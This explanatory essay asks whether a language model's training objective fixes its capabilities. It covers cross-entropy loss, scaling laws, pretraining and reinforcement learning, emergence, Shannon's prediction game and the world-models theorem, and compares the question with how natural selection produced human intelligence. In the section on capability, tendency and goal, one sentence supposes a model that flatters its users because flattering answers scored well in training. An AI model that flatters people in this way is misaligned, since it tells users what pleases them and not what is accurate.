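# Does a model's training objective determine its capabilities?

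## What does a training objective ask of a model?

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text and predicts what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on such models. To train a model, developers choose a quantity, called the training objective, and a computer adjusts the weights to improve that quantity. For the first and longest part of training, the objective is how well the model predicts the next piece of text.

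People draw opposite conclusions from the fact that language models are trained to predict text. Some hold that a system trained only to predict text can do only that, however impressive the text looks. Others reply that natural selection favors only reproduction, yet it produced animals that navigate, plan and do geometry. Both arguments are hard to judge without knowing what a training objective measures and what it leaves unspecified.

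### Predicting a token

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, a token is usually close to a whole word. German needs more tokens per word. In an example from the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy becomes 27 tokens.

Given the words "So long and thanks for", a model returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text.

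Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token without requiring it to write, because the training text already contains the right answers. Jurafsky and Martin compare this to a guessing game named after Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. One player holds a passage, and the other guesses it word by word, learning the correct word after each guess. Likewise, the model predicts each token from the actual preceding text, regardless of what it predicted earlier.

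The score for each guess is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. If the model put probability 1/4 on the true token, the loss is 2 bits. If it put 1/2 there, the loss is 1 bit, and complete confidence in the right token costs nothing. In the example above, "all" costs about 1.2 bits if the text does continue that way, while a text that went on with "that" would cost about 3.6. How the model spread the rest of its probability over the wrong tokens makes no difference at that position. Training works on the average over all T positions in a batch of text:

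L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(token t | all tokens before t)

As *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) explains, a file-compression program that used the model's probabilities could store the text in about as many bits as the model's total loss on it, so predicting the text better is equivalent to compressing it better. Researchers often use natural logarithms instead of base-2 logarithms, in which case *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) gives the code length in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

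### What the loss does to the weights

A new network starts with random weights and predicts badly. The computer takes a batch of text, computes the loss, and works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower that loss, and how steeply. This list of slopes is the gradient. The computer then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: θ ← θ − s·∇L(θ), where θ is the weights, s is the step size and ∇L is the gradient. The rest of training mostly repeats this procedure, called gradient descent, a very large number of times, with another batch each time.

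The loss depends only on the network's output probabilities. Suppose that two networks give identical probabilities throughout a set of arithmetic exercises, one because it has stored the exercises and the other because it adds the numbers. Their losses on that text are equal. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) notes that the definition of a generative model likewise requires the model's distribution to match the data but does not constrain how the model represents that distribution. The method a network learns therefore also depends on other factors, such as the network's size and layout, the variety of the data, and the path that the small training steps take from a random start.

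### How far the loss falls

The pretraining loss falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues popularised in 2022:

L(p, d) = ε + ζ/p^ι + η/d^κ

Here p is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers) and d is the number of training tokens. The loss is the sum of a floor, a penalty for having a finite model, and a penalty for having finite data. The constants ζ and η set the size of the penalties, and the exponents ι and κ set how quickly they shrink. The floor ε is the loss that comes from the unpredictability of text itself, since no reader can always know which word a writer will choose. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) notes that this floor remains even with an infinite model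 and infinite data.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the law to 240 of the training runs by Hoffmann's team and got ε = 1.8172, ζ = 482.01, ι = 0.3478, η = 2085.43 and κ = 0.3658. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, these values give a loss of about 2.53 nats. With seventy times as many parameters and tokens, the loss falls to about 1.97, of which 1.82 is the floor (ε). The geometric mean of the probability assigned to the true token rises from 0.08 to 0.14. Halving the model-size penalty takes roughly seven times as many parameters.

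The floor is extrapolated from a fitted curve, so its value depends on the fit. Hoffmann's team had estimated it at 1.69, and Besiroglu and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to a fitting program that had stopped too early. The formula's constants are also specific to one body of text and one tokenization, and it predicts only average loss, not performance on particular tasks. To get from loss to capabilities, Lourie and colleagues have to add a separate finding that models pretrained on the same data to the same loss end up with the same capabilities.

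### A released model has several objectives

Pretraining produces a base model, which can respond oddly to questions. For The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper typed "who was the president in 1880" into the base version of GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. The model continued the sentence with an invented passage about a president who resigned under fire and a seat in Congress won in 1887. The passage is a reasonable enough continuation of the text but useless as an answer to the question.

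After pretraining, many developers now add a middle stage, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as continued pretraining on 100 to 500 billion tokens of selected text, heavy in mathematics, science and code. The next stage is instruction tuning, or supervised finetuning, which trains the model on curated instructions paired with good responses. The loss is still cross-entropy, but *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) defines it over the tokens of the response, given the instruction.

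Reinforcement learning optimizes a different quantity. The model writes a whole answer, something scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Amo Alonso and Pavone write the objective as the expected value of a reward R(x) over texts x that the model produces. Pretraining instead averages over texts from the training corpus. In reinforcement learning there is no true next token to match, and an answer that no human ever wrote can get the highest score.

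The reward may come from a second model that has learned which answers people prefer, or from a program that checks the result. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a case where programs did the checking. Every prompt in Mellum2's reinforcement learning had an unambiguous automatic test of correctness, so the developers didn't train a preference model. They ran reinforcement learning twice, from two differently tuned starting points and with different mixes of problems, and produced two models.

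A released model is therefore trained on several objectives in succession, and "trained to predict the next token" best describes the base model. Piper concludes that today's chatbots are not simply next-token predictors. A reader replied under the column that they all are, at every stage, and that tuning only shifts the predictions. The two disagree largely about what "next-token predictor" means. Tuning changes the quantity that training increases, but the model still produces text through a probability for each next token.

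The sources disagree more substantially about how much each stage contributes. Amo Alonso and Pavone credit pretraining with the model's general capabilities and say that instruction tuning mostly elicits and formats them, while Piper credits almost all the intelligent behaviour to the later stages. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes an experiment that fits neither view well. The same reinforcement-learning recipe greatly improved reasoning in Qwen models but failed in Llama models, which the guide explains by saying that only the Qwen models already showed some self-correction. If so, the later objective contributed a lot, but its effect depended on behaviour the model already had.

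### Getting a task out of a model without training

A base model will often answer a question if the text before it makes an answer the likely continuation. If "Q:" comes before a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species* and "A:" comes after it, the model is likely to continue with "Charles" and then "Darwin". Jurafsky and Martin attribute this to the many lists of questions and answers in the training data.

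Users can also put a few solved examples in the prompt, which is called few-shot prompting. When a model picks up a task from instructions or examples in the prompt, this is called in-context learning. It changes the activity inside the network but not the weights. The word "learning" may suggest too much, since Jurafsky and Martin report that examples with wrong answers can still improve performance. The examples seem mainly to show the task and the form the answer should take.

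### Capability, tendency and goal

The base model that goes off topic after a bare question but answers a labelled one has a capability without the matching tendency. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model can do something if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they assume that current models are not agents. To test whether a model has a capability, an evaluator has to choose a set of problems and a standard of success, such as pairs of two-digit numbers and the correct sum. A single failure on a clumsy prompt is weak evidence that the model lacks the capability.

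A tendency, or propensity, is a systematic leaning in what a model does. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) distinguish tendencies from capabilities by their effect on success. More capability never hurts, but a tendency can hurt by being too strong or too weak. Suppose a model must choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. An overly cautious model takes the first and a reckless one takes the last, though both may be able to calculate the averages. The group also found that capabilities and tendencies together predicted performance better than either did alone.

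A goal is an outcome that a system represents and selects its actions to bring about. A model can have a tendency without having a goal. For example, it may flatter its users because flattering answers scored well in training, without representing their approval as an outcome to pursue. The training objective also does not automatically become the model's goal. A program outside the network computes the loss during training, and in ordinary use the loss is not computed at all. Whether a network comes to pursue something like its objective depends on the network and cannot be determined from the formula for the loss.

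### Two meanings of "emergent"

Writers on language models call an ability emergent in at least two senses that matter here. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, count four in the literature, and the first on their list is an ability that a model has although nobody explicitly trained it for that. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, use the word for an ability that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Their examples include three-digit addition by few-shot prompting, where the GPT-3 models scored near zero until they reached 13 billion parameters. (Whether such jumps are real or come from the way researchers score the tests is a dispute of its own.)

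An ability can be emergent in one of these two senses but not the other. Wei and colleagues also describe models that researchers had finetuned to write out the intermediate steps of eight-digit addition. The finetuning helped only in models of about 40 million parameters or more, so the ability emerged with size even though researchers had trained for it directly. An ability that nobody trained for could also improve smoothly as models get larger.

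"Not trained for" can mean that an ability is missing from the training objective or from the training data. The first is much more common. The objective doesn't include arithmetic, for example, but the web is full of it, and predicting that text well requires getting sums right. Rogers and Luccioni argue that calling an ability emergent in a strict sense requires showing that nothing in the training data could have taught it, and they knew of no case where anyone had shown this. For emergence, complexity scientists instead require the system to reorganise in a way that lets one describe it in new and often shorter terms, according to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025).

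### Three claims in one sentence

"It was only trained to predict the next token" can carry three different claims, and people slide between them.

On one view, the objective sets an upper limit on capabilities, so a model can do only what its objective measures. The relevant evidence is what models can do when suitably prompted, especially on tasks that no one trained them on.

One claim is that a model's training objective determines its capabilities, and through them its behaviour. If so, anyone who knew the objective could predict which abilities a model would acquire and how it would use them. The claim could be false even if the objective set an upper limit on capabilities, because many different models might fall within that limit. It would be doubtful if the same objective gave different results with other data, another architecture or a larger network.

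One claim is that the training objective describes the model's inner workings. If so, a model trained to predict text would only be working out which words tend to follow which, and "predicting the next token" would fully explain how it reaches its answers. Test performance is only indirect evidence about this, since quite different mechanisms can produce the same output. Looking inside the network gives more direct evidence. The dispute over whether language models are "stochastic parrots", systems that string words together by their statistics without understanding their meaning, is largely about this claim.

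## Why would predicting text reward skills beyond word statistics?

What people write depends on facts, calculations, plans and beliefs that the words only partly show. For example, the total on an invoice comes from adding up the lines above it. A model can lower its loss for a while by learning which words are common and which tend to occur together. After that, many of its remaining errors are on words like the invoice total. To predict these better, the argument goes, the model has to work out some of what determined them. So if training keeps lowering the loss, it should favour networks that can add, recall facts and follow a plot, even though none of these skills appears in the formula for the loss.

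If a text contains "347 + 589 =", a model that can predict only that a three- or four-digit number comes next will have a loss of roughly 10 bits on the answer, while a model that can add will have almost none. Stories reward a different skill. *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (Nolfi, 2023) points out that predicting what a character will say next requires separating what has happened in the story from what that character knows. For example, if Anna moves the keys while Ben is out, the model should predict that Ben will look for them in the old place.

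The best-known example comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and for years its chief scientist. In *What, if anything, do AIs understand?*, a 2022 episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast, Sutskever describes a mystery novel in which the detective is about to name the culprit on the last page. A reader who has paid close attention might narrow the next word down to two or three names, and Sutskever argues that a network that guessed as well would have understood something significant about the book. Sutskever made the point more generally to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2023, arguing that the statistics of text come from people who have thoughts, feelings and ideas, so compressing those statistics well requires understanding those people. Sutskever concedes that "understanding" is a nebulous concept. Prediction is easy to measure, though, so developers have something definite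 to improve.

### How much do word statistics leave over?

Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) measures how much different kinds of knowledge about English help predict its text. Someone who knows nothing about English needs 4.76 bits to encode each letter, counting the space as a 27th letter. Knowing how common each letter is reduces that to 4.03 bits. Statistics on pairs of letters reduce it to 3.32, on triples to 3.1, and the frequencies of whole words to 2.14.

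To get further, Shannon had a person guess the next letter of a passage. Given the previous 100 letters, the reader was right on the first attempt in 80 cases out of 100. Shannon calculated from the number of guesses that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. In one game, which used the sentence "There is no reverse on a motorcycle", the reader took 15 guesses to find the first letter of "reverse" and 7 to find the first letter of "motorcycle", but then got each of the next four letters of "motorcycle" on the first try. Knowing how words are spelled is enough to guess how they end, but guessing how a word starts takes grammar, a sense of the topic and perhaps, in this case, some knowledge of motorcycles.

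So a reader needs at least 0.8 fewer bits per letter than someone who knows only word frequencies. Some of that difference must come from grammar and stock phrases, and Shannon's samples were small. Later estimates fall in the same range. Teahan and Cleary (1996), in *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*, report that Cover and King's 1978 gambling method gave an upper bound of 1.25 bits. Mahoney, in *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, puts the true value at 1.1 bits or less and draws the strong conclusion from the game that predicting text as well as a human does is equivalent to solving the problem of artificial intelligence.

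Shannon also saw that prediction can compress a text. If a dash replaces every letter the reader guesses correctly, an identical twin who makes the same guesses can restore the original. Likewise, one copy of a language model can compress a text and a second copy can restore it. The lower the model's loss, the shorter the compressed text.

Thinking of prediction as compression makes it clearer why learning a rule can work better than memorizing a list. A file that separately stores each answer to a million sums like the one above needs about 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. If the program that unpacks the file can add, the answers take up almost no space. In a 2023 conversation with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, Ilya Sutskever says that good compression has to extract the "hidden secrets" in the data (transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). He calls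 text a projection of the world, and expects a network to recover more of that world as its predictions get more accurate.

### The last fractions of a bit

The skills that people care about most account for very little of the loss. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, gives rough figures for a model's loss during training, in bits per character. A model that guesses bytes at random has a loss of 8 bits. Learning letter and space frequencies lowers the loss to around 5, learning spelling and punctuation to between 3 and 4, and learning associations between words to a little under 3. The model's sentences start to make sense at about 2 bits.

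Once a model has learned word statistics, mistakes that any reader would notice add little to its average prediction error. Gwern gives the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". Choosing between "he" and "she" at random adds 1 bit of error, or about 0.014 bits per character over the sentence's 73 characters. Describing someone as alive and then, ten sentences later, as dead adds even less per character. Gwern puts human performance at about 0.7 bits per character and argues that a model would need common sense, causal reasoning and insight into other people's schemes to reach it. In Gwern's phrase, "the last bits are deepest". Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* likewise suggests that the small improvements late in scaling could be disproportionately valuable.

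In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) offer some evidence that text contains this kind of long-range structure. They had four open models play Shannon's game. On web pages, the models' loss per character was still falling with about 10,000 characters of context, a hundred times as much as Shannon's reader had, though on poems it seemed to level off. They also trained one of the models from scratch. It got close to its final performance quickly with short contexts but improved much more slowly with long ones, which is roughly the order that Gwern describes.

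The models could have done all this without following a plot. As a text gets longer, its topic and style also become clearer, and that alone makes the next word easier to guess. Scheibner and colleagues consider this explanation, but reply that for it to hold, the words would have to be surprisingly predictable once the topic was known, at less than half a bit per character.

Average loss is also a poor guide to which skills a model has. By the scaling law that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens has a loss of about 1.97 nats, or 2.84 bits, per token. At four to five characters per token this is 0.57 to 0.71 bits per character, about the same as Gwern's figure for people. The comparison is loose, because the texts and alphabets differ, but models of roughly that size existed by 2022 and nobody mistook them for human reasoners.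 In the 2023 interview, Patel told Sutskever that current models seemed bad at multi-step reasoning. (Sutskever's answer was that they were quite good at it when allowed to think out loud.)

A model can match a person's average loss at predicting text by knowing far more names, quotations and boilerplate, and still do worse on the sentences that take thought. Gwern's argument is about a model that predicts as well as a person on every string, which is a more demanding test than a low average loss. A model that passed this test would be hard to dismiss, but training loss is an average, so it can't show whether a model has passed.

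### Indirect acquisition

Nolfi uses the term "indirect acquisition" for the way language models gain their skills. Predicting text accurately requires understanding the text that came before, and understanding requires cognitive skills, so training a model to predict produces those skills as a side effect. Nolfi sees the same process in evolution, where walking and flying arose from molecules replicating, and in robotics. Groups of robots that experimenters selected for foraging began to communicate, and a robotic hand that learned to solve a Rubik's cube also learned to rotate and shift objects with its fingers.

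Nolfi accepts that the more indirect the link between a skill and the rewarded task, the less likely the skill is to develop. Theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and want, is a long way from guessing words, so its appearance in language models needs explaining. Nolfi suggests three enabling factors:

- The prediction error is highly informative, because it gives a reliable measure of the system's knowledge and skills.
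- Written language is predictable. A robot acts in a physical world where tiny differences grow into large ones, and this limits how far ahead anything can be foreseen. The symbols on a page don't have that problem.
- There is a huge amount of text ready to use.

The factor about the error signal matters most, but Nolfi overstates it by claiming that better skills always lower the error and that a lower error always means better skills. Getting better at something the text calls for does lower the error, other things being equal. But memorising another million facts also lowers it, so a lower error doesn't reliably show better skills. The factor about predictability also needs some care, because text about the weather or the stock market is no easier to predict than the weather or the stock market. The training text does provide a fixed record, in which the right answer is always available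 for checking.

Nolfi also claims that skills acquired this way come integrated, because each skill helps with prediction only to the extent that it works together with the others. Knowing that Rome is the capital of Italy doesn't help a model predict a sentence unless it can also tell that the next word should name a capital city. This would explain why users can get facts out of a model by asking in ordinary language, and why models can combine a guess about a character's goals with reasoning about what the character could do to reach them. Engineers who built a database, a grammar and a reasoning program separately would still have to connect them, and each connection would take substantial work.

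### The arithmetic of a rare skill

Suppose that some skill matters for only 1 token in 10,000, and that on those tokens it raises the probability of the true token from 0.1 to 0.9. The loss on such a token falls from 3.32 bits to 0.15 bits:

log₂(1/0.1) − log₂(1/0.9) = log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits

Averaged over all tokens, the saving is 3.17/10,000, or about 0.0003 bits per token. If the model's total loss is 2.84 bits per token, the skill lowers it by about one part in 9,000, which is too small to notice on a chart of the loss.

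Gradient descent can find the skill anyway, because every token contributes separately to the gradient. With the cross-entropy loss, the pressure to raise the network's score for the true token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gave it. The pressure is therefore 90 times as strong when p is 0.1 as when p is 0.99. Unpredictable tokens, like the name of a new character, also exert strong pressure, but if the model's probabilities for them are already right, these pressures cancel out on average. The pressure from tokens that the model could predict better accumulates.

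A crude calculation shows why the amount of text matters. Suppose each relevant token pushes a weight one unit in the helpful direction, and every other token pushes it one unit in a random direction. After N tokens, the helpful pushes add up to N/10,000 and the random ones to about √N.

| Tokens seen | Helpful pushes | Typical size of the random sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 1,000 |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 10,000 |
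| 1 trillion | 100 million | 1 million |

In a batch of a million tokens, the noise is much larger than the signal. After a trillion tokens, the signal is a hundred times as large as the noise. On the same assumptions, a skill ten times rarer needs a hundred times as much text to stand out equally well. Real training is messier, because the weights change during training and most tokens barely affect the weights that matter for any one skill. The skill's effect is too small to notice in the per-token average, but over a trillion tokens it saves about 40 megabytes of compressed text.

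The calculation assumes that gradient descent can learn the skill in small steps, which requires a slightly better version of the skill to give slightly better predictions. If a skill improves predictions only when it is complete, gradient descent gets no signal for learning its parts. Addition meets the condition well. The answer to "347 + 589 =" carries roughly 10 bits of uncertainty, and knowing only that 7 + 9 ends in 6 removes about 3.3 of them. Judging the approximate size of the answer removes a few more, and handling the carries removes the rest.

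### What a capable agent must have learned

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove something similar for agents, which choose actions to reach goals. In *General agents contain world models*, they show mathematically that, under certain assumptions, an agent cannot become good at a wide range of goals without learning how its environment works.

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The rules stay the same over time, there are at least two actions, and the agent can see exactly which state it is in. The goals are sequences such as "reach this state, then that one", or a choice between several sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. Richens and colleagues then show how to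 estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to another given state, using nothing but the agent's choices. The estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. For example, suppose a lever opens a door with unknown probability P. An experimenter has the agent press the lever 100 times and offers it a choice of two goals, either that the door opens at most k times or that it opens more than k times. The agent's first move commits it to one goal. A competent agent chooses the more likely goal, unless the two are nearly equally likely. If the experimenter repeats the offer with increasing k, the agent will switch from "more than k" to "at most k" near k = 100P. If it switches at around 30, the experimenter can infer that P is about 0.3 without looking inside the agent.

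The bound tightens as the goals get longer. For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 at depth 101 and at most 0.007 at depth 10,001. The bound allows large relative errors when P is tiny, so agents can still know little about rare events. Richens and colleagues also prove that the result does not extend to agents that aim only at the very next step. They construct one that is optimal for all such goals, but nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from its choices.

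Real agents are unlikely to meet the theorem's assumptions exactly. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments that the agent can only partly observe. For agents that choose partly at random, the theorem needs a stricter success condition (δ below one half) and gives a less precise estimate. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

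A base language model is trained to predict text, and an ideal text predictor contains, by definition, a model of how text continues. The theorem leaves open whether it also contains a model of the doors and levers that the text describes. The theorem is more relevant to models that developers train further for long, multi-step tasks. Richens and colleagues suggest that it could explain some abilities that nobody trained for, since a world model that an agent learned for one set of goals contains information that would help with others.

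The theorem shows only that the information is present in the agent's choices, and the agent might not use it to plan. The theorem also assumes that the agent is already competent, so it gives no reason to think any particular training process will produce such an agent.

### An incentive is not an acquisition

The case for text prediction has the same gap. It shows that a model with certain skills would have a lower loss, but not that training will find such a model. Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* calls the argument "logically impeccable" but adds that it never seemed convincing. Learning to reason from text might have required more text than exists, impossibly large networks, or a different architecture. A model might also have kept absorbing facts forever without learning anything deeper. GPT-3 changed Gwern's mind because it could do things that GPT-2 could not. The argument explains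 why such a result was possible, but it took an experiment to show that it would happen at an affordable scale.

Shortcuts are one reason for the gap. The rule "people look for things where they last left them" correctly predicts where Ben will look for the keys, and a model could apply it without representing anyone's beliefs. Similarly, the training data may include a plot summary that names the culprit in a well-known mystery. Nolfi cites a study in which GPT-4 solved 95% of 40 classic tests of whether someone can recognise another person's false belief. Real theory of mind would produce a score like that, but familiarity with a much-discussed kind of puzzle could also account for some of it.

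Gwern argues that neural networks first learn memorised fragments and superficial cues, because these are the quickest to learn, and stop relying on them only when the data become too varied. Gwern estimates that a network could store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would take up. But there are 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers and about 810 billion pairs of six-digit numbers, so a table of stored answers soon takes up more space than the general method. Memorising is also less useful when most of the training text is new. GPT-3's training covered only about half of its dataset, so a stored answer helped only if the same case came up again in another document.

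This reply works well for arithmetic, where new cases never run out. It is weaker for situations that writers describe in the same few ways, because a shortcut may keep working throughout training. A test for the skill therefore needs cases unlike those in the training text, such as one where Ben can see the keys through a window.

Networks also have a limited number of weights, so learning one skill can leave fewer for others. If the same weights could support either a skill that saves 0.0003 bits per token or facts that save 0.001, training favours the facts because they lower the loss more. Networks can fail to learn even very common regularities. Scheibner and colleagues were surprised by how much their four models disagreed when given fewer than 100 characters of context. The models seemed to be missing some of the structure that spelling and grammar impose, even though they predicted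 long texts well and knowing that structure would have helped with almost every sentence in their training data. The training loss covers whole texts of thousands of tokens, so the opening characters contribute little to it.

Sutskever's emphasis has shifted since 2023. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he now describes 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and the years from 2026 as another age of research. This is compatible with the claim that perfect prediction would require understanding, but it suggests that Sutskever no longer sees larger networks and datasets as the obvious way to get closer to perfect prediction.

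A language model can't learn to make some predictions, however much they would reduce its loss. Suppose that a web page prints a 617-digit number and then its two prime factors, each about 309 digits long. A model that can't factor the number has a loss of about 1,000 bits on the first prime, more than 300 times what the rare skill saved on each occasion. But no known method would let an ordinary computer factor such a number in a practical amount of time, and a language model does only a fixed amount of calculation before each token. Training is also unlikely to build the skill gradually, since knowing a little about factoring hardly improves the guess at any digit. The second prime is much easier to predict, because the model can find it by long division once the first is on the page. Whoever wrote the page only had to choose two primes and multiply them, which is why the AI safety researcher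 Eliezer Yudkowsky uses lists of this kind to argue that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it.

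## How did selection for replication produce intelligence?

Natural selection took roughly four billion years to get from self-copying molecules to people who prove theorems. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace, who each discovered natural selection, disagreed about how this happened.

### What natural selection requires

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's theory to a short recipe, which exists in several versions. In the one that Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, mostly uses, there are three conditions:

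- Members of a species differ in body or behaviour.
- The differences are partly heritable, so offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals.
- Some variants leave more offspring than others.

If all three hold for the same trait, the trait will usually become more common or less common. A variant's fitness is how successful it is at leaving offspring.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* takes an example from Darwin, in which long-legged wolves run faster, catch more prey and so raise more young. Suppose long-legged wolves leave three surviving pups for every two from short-legged wolves, and pups inherit their parents' leg length. If 1 wolf in 100 starts out with long legs, the share of long-legged wolves will be 37% after ten generations and 97% after twenty.

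Lewontin's 1970 recipe for evolution by natural selection required fitness itself to be heritable, but Godfrey-Smith points out that this is unnecessary. If tall individuals have more offspring in one generation and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height no longer affects reproductive success. Counting individuals' offspring can also mislead, because it ignores how quickly they reproduce. Suppose two kinds of microbe both split in two, one every day and the other every two days. Each individual has two offspring, but after ten days one cell of the faster kind has become 1,024 cells and one of the slower kind has become 32.

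None of the conditions mentions intelligence, complexity or progress. They don't mention a purpose either.

### An optimiser without a goal

In the wolf example, the population changes because some wolves starve and others breed. This process involves no foresight. A biologist can calculate fitness by counting pups, but the process would run the same way if nobody had ever thought of the concept of fitness.

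Still, the results often look like the work of a designer who wanted organisms to reproduce. Biologists therefore ask what an animal would do if it were trying to maximise its fitness, then check whether real animals do that. Birch explains in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* that this approach does not assume the organism is a rational agent. A plant can behave "as if" it were maximising something. Gardner (2017) argues in *The purpose of adaptation* that such predictions are only approximate but often useful, and that when one fails badly, biologists have usually misunderstood something about the organism.

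The mathematical support for this practice is a theorem that the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. According to the theorem, natural selection increases a population's average fitness by an amount equal to the genetic variance in fitness. A variance is never negative, so selection on its own never lowers average fitness. Many biologists took this to mean that populations keep getting fitter, until simple models showed that average fitness can fall.

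Gardner explains the conflict using selfish behaviour. For example, suppose every animal leaves 1 offspring, plus 2 times the share of selfless animals in the population, and selfish animals leave an extra 0.5. When half the animals are selfish, the selfless ones leave 2 offspring and the selfish ones 2.5, for an average of 2.25. In the next generation, about 56% are selfish. That change alone would raise the average by 0.03, which is the part Fisher's theorem describes. But every animal now has more selfish neighbours, which reduces each one's offspring by 0.11, so the average falls by 0.08. Selfish animals leave more offspring than selfless ones at every stage, but the population average falls from 3, when all are selfless, to 1.5, when none are.

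Gardner concludes that individuals will still appear designed to maximise their own fitness or, when they interact with relatives, a version of it that also counts effects on those relatives. Birch doubts that any such principle holds in general, and would prefer that biologists show, trait by trait, that the right conditions held. Sickle-cell anaemia is a well-known difficulty for such a principle. One copy of the gene protects against malaria and two copies cause the disease, so selection that keeps the gene in the population also keeps producing sick children. Birch and Gardner both accept that average fitness can fall, and neither thinks selection has a goal.

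### Wallace's puzzle

Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, came to believe that it could not explain the human mind. He first suggested this in an 1869 review and gave the full argument in *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man* (1870). He argued that selection preserves a trait only if, and only as far as, it is useful. It can make an animal slightly better than its rivals, but it can't prepare an organ for needs that will arise thousands of years later. Yet prehistoric skulls were about as large as modern ones. On a scale where the average great ape brain is 10, Wallace put the average brain of the peoples whom Victorians called savages at 26 and that of "civilised man" at 32.

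Wallace thought that living as a hunter or gatherer took hardly more thought than living as an ape, so a brain slightly larger than a gorilla's would have been enough. He believed early humans could have had no use for geometry, arithmetic or the musical range of the human voice, yet already had the organs for all of them. He compared this to plants and animals that people have bred for their own ends, such as wheat and the London dray-horse, and inferred that "a superior intelligence" had guided human development in a similar way.

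Darwin was already worried when he wrote to Wallace on 27 March 1869, before reading the review: "I hope you have not murdered too completely your own & my child." After reading it, he wrote on 14 April, "I differ grievously from you, & I am very sorry for it", and saw no need for an additional cause. Wallace replied good-humouredly on 18 April, admitting that he would have found the same opinions just as wild a few years earlier.

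Few scientists now accept Wallace's conclusion, and the description of foragers' lives was badly wrong and contemptuous. But the puzzle doesn't depend on either. People can do calculus, even though being able to do it never helped their ancestors have more children. Wallace reasoned that a process that rewards only survival and reproduction can produce only as much ability as they require. The claim that a training objective sets an upper limit on capabilities has the same form.

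### Tools, partners and language

In *The cognitive niche*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2010) first argues that foraging rewards a great deal of intelligence. Apart from fruit, nearly everything an animal eats is part of another organism, which has evolved defences such as speed, armour or poison. Predators and grazers normally overcome these defences by evolving better weapons or livers that can break down the poison, which takes many generations. Humans overcome them by predicting the effects of their own actions. This lets them invent a trap in an afternoon, far faster than their prey can evolve a response.

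Pinker borrows an example from the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon, who watched Yanomamö hunters in the Amazon catch armadillos. The hunters recognise an occupied burrow by the insects around its entrance. They burn crusts from old termite nests, which give off thick smoke, then watch for the smoke to find the other exits and seal them. Once, after they had dug several holes in the wrong places, one man pushed a knotted vine down the burrow and twirled it while the others listened at ground level for the knot. He marked the spot, then laid the vine along the ground to measure where to dig. This time they found the armadillo at the first attempt. This is hard to reconcile with Wallace's idea that foragers show no more forethought than a fox burying its food.

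The hunt also took several people, who had to share what they knew. Pinker thinks that know-how, cooperation between unrelated people and language evolved together because each made the others more valuable. Language lets people teach a skill such as fishing easily and without losing it themselves, as they would lose a fish they gave away, so knowledge is worth trading. Figures on hunter-gatherers fit the idea that these skills take long to learn but are useful once learned. Men eat more than they bring in until they are 18, and their output peaks at 32, stays level until about 45 and then declines slowly until 65.

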